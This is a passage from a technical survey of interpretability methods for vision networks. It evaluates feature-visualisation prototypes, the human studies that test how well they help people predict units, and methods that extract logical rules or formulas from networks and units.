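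For linear units, changing the search constraint can solve the problem. As with the three-pixel unit, limiting the length of the input vector to 1 makes the prototype proportional to the weights. The prototype is then about (0.99, 0.11) for 0.9a + 0.1b and (0.11, 0.99) for 0.1a + 0.9b. If inputs can also be negative, the highest and lowest activations are 0.906 and −0.906. Half their difference is the length of the weight vector, and multiplying the prototype by this length recovers the weights, 0.9 and 0.1. The average of the two activations is the bias, which is 0 here.

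Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make prediction possible for linear functions in a similar way. The method does not work for deep units in general, because their activations aren't weighted sums of pixels.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem rules out a guarantee that prediction works for every possible unit, but it doesn't show that prediction fails for most units in trained networks. The researchers included functions that training could produce, but they also let the training data vary. Two functions with the same extremes may each be the best solution for a different dataset, whereas someone studying an ImageNet classifier knows which dataset it was trained on.

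Whether the difference between the two example units matters depends on the data. Their activations differ by 0.8 × (a − b). If a and b are neighbouring pixels, they are nearly equal in most photographs. A difference of 0.05 between the pixels makes one unit more active than the other by only 0.04, so confusing the two units would rarely matter. If a and b measure the amounts of two concepts that seldom appear together, such as snow and birds, most pictures containing either concept are close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the units differ most.

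Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but they don't establish how often training learns them. People can predict some units' responses from prototypes better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, because success on some units doesn't guarantee success on others.

The researchers also tested whether units that behave more like linear functions are easier for people to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they started searches from real images and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradient turned less at the start of the search tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and people's interpretability scores. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02). The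 researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Prototypes are even less reliable if someone wants them to mislead. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a person with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading prototypes while barely changing its accuracy.

### Prototypes with more natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, replied to an earlier version of this work. They accept that prototypes come with no formal guarantee, but object that test sets don't either, because two networks can agree on every test image and differ on a later one. This is correct, but if 50,000 test images are a random sample of what the network will encounter, its measured accuracy is very likely to be within half a percentage point of its true accuracy. The highest and lowest points of a function aren't a random sample, so they don't support such an estimate.

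Their main reply is a stricter way to make class prototypes. They require a prototype to activate the class output strongly while keeping activations throughout the network close to those for real images. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the network considers every class about equally likely.
2. Change the pixels directly, without the Fourier waves that Olah and colleagues use, to raise the logit of the chosen class.
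3. Penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels.
4. Randomly rescale, rotate and shift the image during the search, which lasts 512 steps.

Before the search, Tagade and Rumbelow chose the strength of the random changes by trying 125 combinations on the "goldfish" class in ResNet-18 and keeping the one whose prototype best matched the average activations of 100 goldfish photographs. The search itself doesn't use this measure of how natural the activations are.

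They then made prototypes for 11 random classes in ResNet-18 and Inception-V1. For each class, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs and computed the rank correlation of other activations with this average. The table gives the means over all layers.

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the class | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
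| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Applying the earlier formula to these means gives scores of about 1.4 and 1.6. By contrast, three ResNet-18 prototypes made with Olah and colleagues' method had correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31, below the average for photographs of other classes. The new prototypes for the same three classes had correlations of 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. Since the new procedure changes several things at once, this comparison doesn't show which change was responsible for the higher correlations.

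A prototype can score above 1 if it contains mainly what the photographs of a class have in common. Suppose the activations for each photograph consist of a shared pattern plus an unrelated individual pattern of equal strength. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of 0.5, while the shared pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with each. If photographs of different classes have a correlation of 0, the shared pattern scores 1.4.

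Geirhos and colleagues compared prototypes with individual photographs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared them with an average of 100 photographs. In the calculation above, averaging removes most of the individual patterns, so the shared pattern's correlation with the average rises to nearly 1. But a photograph's correlation with the average also rises, to 0.71, and the score is still 1.4. Using the average is therefore unlikely to explain the better result by itself.

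The results have other weaknesses. The raw correlations for photographs of the same class and of other classes are close through most of the network, so a small change in a prototype's correlation changes its score a lot. The prototypes were also not closer to the class average in every layer. On rank correlation, the researchers' criterion held in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 147 of Inception-V1's 224. On the total absolute difference between activations, prototypes were closer than photographs in 55 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in Inception-V1. The researchers also chose the method's settings with the same measure they later used to test it, which favours the method, although the test covered other classes and a second network.

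Tagade and Rumbelow went on to use two ResNet-18 prototypes to predict mistakes on real images. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would do worse on darker-skinned people in gowns. It recognised the gown in 72.5% of images of lighter-skinned people and 60% of images of darker-skinned people. They describe collecting 50 images for each group, and with so few, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. (A rate of 72.5% is also impossible with exactly 50 images, so the number tested is unclear.)

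The face was much weaker in the prototype for "mortarboard", the flat cap worn at graduation. This led to the prediction that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was visible, even with no gown in the picture. Accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The effect was larger and the prediction more specific than in the other case. Both results were in the predicted direction, but two hand-picked cases can't show how often such predictions fail.

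### Whether newer methods pass

Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did so, using ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. Its method changes a photograph to activate a chosen unit more strongly, and penalizes changes that move activations in an early layer too far from those for the original. By this measure, the resulting images were more similar to photographs of the target class than those photographs were to each other, while conventional prototypes scored low.

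The method itself partly explains this success, since the search begins with a photograph and the penalty keeps some activations close to the photograph's. A moderate penalty worked best. Without a penalty, the images became more like conventional prototypes, and with a very strong one, they matched photographs well in early layers but less well in later ones. Natural activations also don't prove that the original photograph contained the feature. When the researchers made a photograph of an iguana activate the "school bus" output, the search changed the picture substantially, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana.

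VITAL seems a natural candidate for the check because it matches a prototype's activations to those of real images, but Görgün and colleagues did not report the check. Their closest measurement compares images in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, where VITAL's class images were much nearer to real photographs (a distance of 59) than MACO's were (361). This is only one late layer, and the conventional prototypes in Inception-V1 had their lowest scores in much earlier layers.

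VITAL might not pass in the early layers, because it matches how often each activation value occurs in a channel but ignores where it occurs. If a channel's activations are 0, 1, 0, 0 for a photograph and 0, 0, 0, 1 for the prototype, VITAL treats them as a perfect match, although their correlation is −0.33. Photographs of the same class also differ in where activations occur, so VITAL's score would have to be measured.

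Zhou and colleagues evaluated their diffusion-based images mainly by activation, picture quality and people's ratings. These images might score well on the check because they look much like photographs. But a realistic image of a cow on grass would also score well, even if the unit responded only to the grass.

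## Whether prototypes help people predict a unit

A prototype may help a person guess which photographs will activate a unit, even if the prototype itself activates the unit in an unusual way. Researchers have tested this by showing people pictures that represent a unit, asking them how the unit responds to new photographs, and counting the correct answers. Repeating the test with real top-activating images instead of prototypes shows whether computing a prototype is worth the effort.

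### Choosing between two photographs

The standard test comes from *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). A participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a filter in GoogLeNet, nine that activate it very little, and two new photographs, one from each end of the filter's activation range. The participant chooses the photograph they think activates the filter more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references are either prototypes made with Olah and colleagues' method or real images, and a control condition has no references.

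In an experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time with prototypes, 92% with real images, and close to 50% without references. Prototypes therefore helped a lot, but real images, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. People were also more confident with real images than with prototypes, and answered correctly 3.7 seconds faster on average.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of references. With a single strongly activating image, participants were right about 65% of the time if it was a prototype and 73% if it was real. With all 18 references, they were right 72% of the time with prototypes and 91% with real images. The 72% is ten points lower than in the first experiment, so it is uncertain how much more real images help, but participants did better with them in every condition. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better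 than others, and choosing filters with especially clear prototypes made no significant difference.

Real references may have an unfair advantage because the new pictures are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend testing with natural images because the purpose is to explain how units respond to them. A more serious problem is that participants can answer correctly without knowing what causes the activation. Suppose a filter responds to beaks, and its top photographs all show birds on grass. A participant who thinks it detects grass will still be right if the more activating new photograph also contains grass. Prototypes are supposed to leave out such accompanying features, but this test doesn't measure whether they do.

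### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can tell which part of a photograph activates a unit. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a plain square covering 90 × 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy, and where the activation stayed highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. If a unit detects beaks, for example, someone who thinks it detects grass would tend to choose wrongly, because the copy with the covered beak still shows the grass.

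The researchers collected answers from 50 crowd workers in each of five groups. The group with no references was right 60% of the time, and the group with prototypes about 67%. The other three groups saw real images, a mixture of real images and prototypes, or real images blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They scored 66% or 67%. References helped a little, but prototypes had no significant advantage over the other kinds.

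People can score above 50% without references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object gives a score of 63%, and so does always choosing the copy whose covered area had less contrast. People who saw prototypes therefore scored only about four points higher than a simple rule that uses no information about the unit. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6% better than the crowd workers.

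However, the squares may have been too large for the test to detect precise knowledge. In a photograph 224 pixels wide and high, a square covers 16% of the image and could hide a bird's whole head. Someone who knows that a unit responds to beaks would then do no better than someone who thinks it responds to heads. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size limits the test's precision. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation, and it varied a lot between units.

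### Larger networks and more training data

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to expect better results from newer networks. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them may have to represent several concepts. Networks trained on more data also make decisions that are more like people's. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units in nine networks (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

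Neither network size nor training data made units easier to predict. With real images, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and they did no better on any other network than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Real images helped more than prototypes in all seven networks where the researchers compared them. The researchers made no prototypes for the other two networks, both vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

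People's scores with prototypes seemed to fall as the networks' classification accuracy rose. This may be partly because researchers had developed the method for making prototypes mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of search steps and the strength of one penalty for each of the seven networks, but could not revisit every choice. Prototypes helped significantly more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with an ordinary ResNet-50. A possible explanation is that the search in ordinary networks is prone to the same kind of noise that makes them misclassify images. Real images helped far more than prototypes even with the resistant network.

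### Answering by elimination

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can pass the two-photograph test without understanding the unit. In one trial, corn appeared among the least activating references and in one of the new photographs. A participant could rule out the corn and choose the other photograph without knowing what activates the unit.

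To measure the effect, the researchers took trials for two networks from the 2023 study and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These images give little information about what activates a unit, so if participants had relied on the strongly activating references, they should have been right about half the time without them. They were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32 (46 participants), both significantly above 50%.

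| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Control with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 23 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible improvement | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the control score from the original score and conclude that the ranking reverses, with ViT-B/32 now ahead. This depends on how one makes the correction. Suppose participants understand the unit in a share k of trials and answer those correctly, and in the rest they do as well as in the control, with accuracy b. Their overall accuracy is then

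a = k + (1 − k)b, so k = (a − b) / (1 − b).

The last row of the table shows that k is almost the same for both networks. The control experiment therefore shows that a three-point difference between networks in the original test means little, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to understand.

For ResNet-50, elimination could account for 10 of the 33 points by which people beat guessing. The researchers didn't run the control on GoogLeNet, so the 82% and 92% for that network can't be corrected in the same way. Elimination may also have widened the gap between real images and prototypes. In the prototype condition, the least activating references were computed images too, and a new photograph of corn is probably harder to match to one of these than to a real photograph of corn. But elimination can't explain the whole gap, since people also did better with real images when Borowski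 and colleagues showed only one strongly activating image. Elimination affects the 2021 test less, because its two choices are copies of the same photograph and the group without references provides a measured baseline.

Elimination can also reflect real knowledge of a unit. If the unit encodes the absence of corn, in Hesse and colleagues' sense, then corn lowers its activation, and a participant who rejects the corn for that reason is using a fact about the unit. If corn is irrelevant to the unit, the participant has learned only which pictures look alike. The control experiment doesn't distinguish these cases.

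### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They studied features that sparse autoencoders had learned from the last layer of six vision transformers. To choose comparable features, they ran the same 559 photographs through every network and took the three features that mattered most to its decision on each one. Participants saw a MACO prototype of the feature, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in them. Then they did one of two tasks:

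- click on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or
- write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The score for a click, which the researchers call localizability, depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 50, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 100. If the average value is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel with a value higher than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100.

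The researchers treat 50 as chance, but in this example random clicks would score 40 on average, and 70% of them would score below 50. This average is lower still when the activation is concentrated in a small area, so scores aren't perfectly comparable across features.

The researchers scored descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured by CLIP, between a description and patches of the top-activating photographs. It averages 0.19 for descriptions of unrelated features. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

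| Network | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

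The last four are foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a basis for many tasks. All four scored significantly lower than ViT-B, a network of similar size trained on labelled images. The smaller ViT-S was less than a point ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 in localizability.

Networks with more concentrated activations had higher localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The uneven scale can't explain this, because it is biased against concentrated features. Performance on other tasks did not significantly predict any of the scores, but with only six networks, a correlation must be very strong to be significant. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and performance on one image-labelling task was not significant, so the study can't rule out that more capable networks are harder to understand.

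These results don't show how much the prototypes helped, because every participant saw a prototype, photographs and heatmaps together. Measuring that would have required a group that didn't see the prototype. The new protocol therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that real images are more helpful.

### Tests of MACO and VITAL

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but the network scored lowest on localizability and agreement. How clear people find a picture therefore does not reliably measure how well they understand a feature. This matters for newer kinds of prototypes, which researchers have tested with both predictions and ratings.

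Fel and colleagues used the test with covered squares to evaluate MACO, which fixes the strength of the waves that make up an image. They analysed the answers of 174 people, after excluding 17 others who had scored significantly below chance. The units were outputs for 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Each participant saw prototypes made with the older Fourier method, MACO prototypes with or without the transparency mask, or no prototypes.

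The researchers first ran a pilot with the squares placed as in the 2021 study, and people without prototypes were right 83% of the time. One of the two squares often covered only background, which made the answer easy to guess. For the main study, they moved that square to another object or to a different part of the same object.

They reported the results as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds were about 2.0 times as high with masked MACO prototypes as with no prototypes, and 2.5 times as high with unmasked ones. If people without prototypes were right 60% of the time, as in the 2021 test, they would be right about 75% of the time with masked MACO prototypes and 79% with unmasked ones. The older prototypes multiplied the odds by about 1.3, which would raise 60% to 66%. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is close to the improvement in 2021.

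MACO prototypes were therefore clearly more helpful than older ones for class outputs. However, no group saw real photographs, so the study doesn't show whether MACO prototypes help as much as photographs do. Class outputs are also easier to interpret than most hidden units, because each represents a named class.

For VITAL, which matches the activations of real images, Görgün and colleagues gave 58 people three tasks:

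- Rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fits the name of its class.
- Rate from 1 to 5 how well an image of a hidden unit fits real patches that strongly activate the unit.
- Describe a class image in a word or short phrase, without seeing the class name.

VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the rating tasks, it received far more scores of 4 and 5 than the other methods. In the description task, a language model measured how close each answer was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods. At the 5th percentile, its similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

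The description task is the most informative of the three, because the name can't influence what people see. The task with real patches favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its image to match patches selected in the same way. A high rating on that task shows that the method achieved its aim, but not that the image helps anyone predict the unit, since people make no predictions in any of the three tasks.

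A separate test with 42 people did, again using covered squares. The units were four class outputs and nine hidden units of ResNet-50.

| Method | Class outputs | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Older Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

For class outputs, the percentages for VITAL and MACO correspond to 42 and 39 right answers out of 42, a difference of three. The scores are far higher than the 67% in the 2021 test, even for the older method, which suggests that the questions were easier. No group answered without prototypes, so it is unclear how many answers people could have guessed from the photographs. The 83% in the MACO pilot shows that this number can be high. As with MACO, nobody compared the prototypes with real images as references.

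### From extreme photographs to ordinary ones

The two-photograph test normally uses new photographs from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues chose such photographs to find the best performance people could achieve, and warned that the results might not hold for less extreme images. The test with covered squares also starts from photographs that strongly activate the unit.

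In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the same references but choosing less extreme new photographs. They tested two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP. At the mildest setting, the more activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only one image in a hundred activated the unit more. Harder settings used the 95th and 85th percentiles. With real images as references, accuracy dropped sharply even at the mildest setting and fell further at the harder ones. With prototypes, which they tested only on ResNet-50, accuracy fell close to 50%. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not always easy to predict with less extreme photographs.

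This would be an unfair test if less extreme activations had a separate cause that the references couldn't show. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. They concluded that the new photographs probably reflected the same behaviour as the references. But a unit with a smooth distribution can respond to more than one kind of thing. This could be true of the filter that Oikarinen and Weng found, which responds most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs. Someone who had seen only snow in the references would have no reason to expect a dog to activate the filter more than a cup.

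Even a photograph at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations is unusual for that unit. Oikarinen and Weng found that most of a filter's effect on the network's output comes from images further down the ranking. People's scores on the most extreme photographs are therefore weak evidence of how well they could predict a unit across those images. Choosing which of two photographs activates a unit more is also easier than estimating an activation, because a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether either photograph activates the unit much.

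## Rules for whole networks and formulas for single units

Someone who sees a prototype still has to guess how the unit responds to other inputs, but a rule gives a definite answer for any input. If the rule is "when the picture contains a bed, the network classifies it as a bedroom", a computer can test it on thousands of pictures and count the exceptions. Researchers have extracted such rules from neural networks since at least the early 1990s. Most of this work describes whole networks, but a logical formula can also describe a single unit.

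### Counting conditions

Suppose a ReLU unit has five inputs, a to e, each of which is either 0 or 1, and its total is

2.1a + 1.9b + 2.0c − 2.0d + 0.1e − 3.

Turning on a, b or c raises the total by about 2, and so does turning off d. If at least three of the conditions a, b, c and "not d" hold, the total is at least 0.9 and the unit is active. If only two hold, the total is at most −0.8. The input e is too weak to matter. For all 32 possible inputs, the unit is therefore active exactly when

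at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d} hold.

This is an M-of-N rule with M = 3 and N = 4. Without a way to count how many conditions are true, expressing it takes four separate rules with three conditions each, and expressing a 10-of-20 rule takes 184,756 rules with ten conditions each.

Towell and Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules from trained networks in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). They reported that the rules were nearly as accurate as the networks and that people could understand them. The networks were a favourable case because Towell and Shavlik had built existing rules into them before training.

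Weights are rarely this even. If b's weight falls from 1.9 to 0.95, the 3-of-4 rule fails for one input. When only b and c are on, the total is −0.05, so the unit is inactive. The table compares four descriptions of the changed unit.

| The unit is active when | Conditions | Inputs described correctly |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| a and c | 2 | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d} | 4 | 31 of 32 (97%) |
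| at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d}, and also a or e | 6 | 32 of 32 (100%) |

The last column gives each description's fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network or unit it describes. The last two conditions in the table raise fidelity by only three points. Fidelity also depends on how often each input occurs. If the one input that the 3-of-4 rule gets wrong made up a fifth of the data, the rule's fidelity would be 80%.

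### Building rules layer by layer

A rule for one unit refers to the units below it, so describing a whole network requires combining rules across layers. Most early methods handled only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended the approach to several in *DeepRED*. DeepRED first describes each class by conditions on the last hidden layer, such as "unit 7 is above 0.4". It then expresses each condition in terms of the layer below, and repeats this until the conditions refer only to the network's inputs.

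The number of rules can grow very quickly. Suppose a class rule has three conditions, and describing each condition takes four alternative rules over the layer below. Combining them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. If each of these has nine conditions, and each condition again takes four rules over the next layer down, the total is 64 × 4⁹, or nearly 17 million, before any simplification.

The full list of rules in *NN2Rules* (2022) breaks the network down completely, so by design it always agrees with the network (100% fidelity). Shorter lists are easier to read but agree less often, although the first few rules provide most of the fidelity.

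However, a longer list from a different method isn't necessarily more faithful. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on small networks. On a benchmark called MAGIC, the layer-by-layer method ECLAIRE produced 392 clauses (combinations of conditions) on average, with a fidelity of 87.4%. Another layer-by-layer method, CGXPLAIN, reached 91.5% with about seven clauses. A rule set can also be too short. On a problem called XOR, the standard rule learner C5.0 returned a single clause, which agreed with the network only 53% of the time.

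NEUROLOGIC reached 90.8% on MAGIC with six clauses, in 17 seconds compared with ECLAIRE's 240. It avoids most of the substitution by writing its rules over the units of one chosen hidden layer. For each class, it finds the units and thresholds that best separate that class from the rest. It records which combinations of these units are active for members of the class, then shortens the list with a decision tree. The resulting rules, such as "p₁ and p₂ and not p₃", mean little to a reader who doesn't know what makes each unit active. For tables of measurements, a second set of rules over the inputs can describe this. Geng and colleagues say there is still no general solution for other kinds of data.

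### Imitating the network from outside

The other approach ignores the weights. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which needs only the network's outputs and some training data. It builds a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result leads either to another test or to a class. The tests can be M-of-N conditions.

In ordinary tree-building, each test leaves fewer examples for choosing the next one. If 303 patients split evenly at each test, only about 19 are left on each branch after four tests. TREPAN generates extra examples by drawing each feature at random from its distribution in the training data, so that the examples satisfy the tests already on the branch, and labels them with the network's outputs. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test.

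TREPAN extends the tree at the branch where doing so is likely to improve fidelity most. To choose it, TREPAN multiplies the share of examples that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 30% of examples reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.03. One that 10% reach, with 40% disagreement, scores 0.04, so it gets the next test.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and tried them on four problems.

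| Problem | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The promoter task is to recognise stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. The tree is nearly as accurate as the network, but they disagree on 14.3% of examples. With only two classes, exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree. The network is wrong on 9.4% of examples and the tree on 12.4%, so both are wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75%. The tree therefore repeats only about 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 83% for the votes, and would be little help in finding out where the promoter network fails.

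TREPAN is poorly suited to images. Its extra examples would look like static if it sampled every pixel independently, and a test such as "pixel 412 is brighter than 0.6" does not describe objects. Rules for image networks usually refer to hidden units or parts of the picture instead.

### Rules for image networks

A filter in a convolutional network can serve as a condition in a rule once its map is reduced to "on" or "off". *ERIC* (Townsend, 2020) approximated a network by logical rules over such filters. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) also used filters as conditions, and found that training the network to use few filters made the rule set much smaller without reducing its fidelity. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained filters to be nearly on or off, which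 reduced the size of the rule sets by 53% on average and brought their accuracy to within 3% of the original networks'.

Vision transformers are harder to describe this way because they have no such filters and mix information from the whole image. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced a transformer's final layer with 128 new units and retrained the network. The training rewarded values close to 0 or 1, few active units per image, and similar activations for images of the same class. A rule learner then learned rules from the resulting table of ones and zeros.

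For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules classified 99% of test images correctly:

1. If the unit labelled "bed" is active, the picture shows a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if a unit labelled with several kitchen objects is inactive, it shows a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if the unit labelled "refrigerator" is active, it shows a kitchen.

The second rule makes sense only after the first has failed, since most bedrooms have no kitchen objects either. The labels are also less reliable than the rules. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the images that most activated each unit and found that the "bed" unit responded to beds, but the other two responded to mixed features.

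The rule sets were small. The rules for ten kinds of scene had 14 conditions in total, compared with 65 for NeSyFOLD on a convolutional network, and the rules for 43 kinds of traffic sign had 51. Padalkar and Gupta report accuracy rather than fidelity. On the ten kinds of scene, their rules classified 94% of images correctly, compared with 76% for an ordinary transformer. The rules describe the retrained network, and their fidelity to the ordinary transformer can't be above 82%, because two classifiers whose accuracies differ by 18 points must disagree on at least 18% of images.

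Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, left the networks unchanged and explained their predictions one image at a time. The final layer's score for a class is a weighted sum of activations. Their method starts with only the biases, adds the contributions to the predicted class from largest to smallest, and stops when that class has the highest score. The selected units therefore always reproduce the prediction, and the finding is how few are needed. The median number was one for ResNet-50, three for a vision transformer, and four and seven for two other ImageNet networks.

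Each selected unit then becomes a condition with its own threshold for each class. Many conditions hold much more often than the method selects their units. For one class in the vision transformer, for example, a condition held for 78.1% of images, but its unit was selected for only 10.0%. A unit can therefore be active for most images in a class without being one of the few units that are enough to decide the class. To find out which parts of an image a condition depends on, Geng and colleagues blur parts of the image until the condition no longer holds.

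### Scorecards

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, give each class a scorecard. Their method divides an image into small areas and assigns each area to one of 20 groups, based on the vision transformer's internal description of it. Ten of the groups can count towards the decision, and the other ten collect irrelevant areas. A small temporary network is given only the locations of the groups and learns to imitate the transformer's decisions for the class. This training shapes the groups. The scorecard then replaces the temporary network. A group earns a fixed number of points if it covers enough of the image, and the scorecard accepts the image if the total is high enough. If every group earned one point, this would be an M-of-N rule.

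The card for "school bus" requires 5 points. One photograph of a school bus scored 14, from groups such as window rows, yellow panels and roof signs. The researchers chose these names after looking at the groups. An ambulance scored 2 points for its wheels. Another group on the card covers the road beneath the bus, so the card includes background as well as parts of the object.

About one ImageNet image in a thousand shows a school bus, so a card that rejected everything would agree with the network 99.9% of the time. Tredowicz and colleagues therefore use balanced fidelity, the average of the agreement on images the network accepts and agreement on images it rejects. A card that rejects everything scores 50% on this measure. Across 20 randomly chosen classes, their cards averaged 98.4%, and 58 of the 60 cards used only four to six groups.

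Most of the rejected images in that test were easy to reject because they showed something quite different. When the researchers used only images from the five classes that the network's final layer treats as most similar, balanced fidelity fell to 85% for school buses and 67% for beagles. A short card can therefore describe how the network distinguishes a beagle from most other things, but not from similar dogs. The researchers also say high fidelity doesn't show that a card reproduces the network's mechanism.

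### A formula for one unit

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe single units with formulas that combine labelled concepts using AND, OR and NOT. They need images in which people have marked what each region shows. For each unit, they enlarge its activation map to the size of the image and call a position active if its activation is in the unit's top 0.5%. They then look for the formula whose regions best match the active positions. The score is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of positions that are both active and covered by the formula, divided by the number that are active, covered or both.

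Suppose an image has ten positions, and a unit is active at positions 1 to 4. Water is at 1, 2, 5 and 6, a river is at 3, and blue is at 5, 6 and 7.

| Formula | Positions covered | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| water OR river | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

Mu and Andreas found this last formula for a real unit, but its IoU was only 0.16, up from 0.14 for water alone.

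Their labels cover 1,105 concepts, which give more than 200 million sets of three before the choice of operators is counted. They therefore keep only the ten best formulas at each length and extend those by one concept. This can miss a good formula if its parts score badly on their own.

They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Some improvement is unavoidable, since a search that allows ten concepts can still return a single concept. Even an IoU of 0.099 is small. It means that a formula and a unit covering equal areas share only 18% of their positions.

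Longer formulas can still correct a misleading label. One unit's best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17. Mu and Andreas looked at 128 units and judged that 69% had a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

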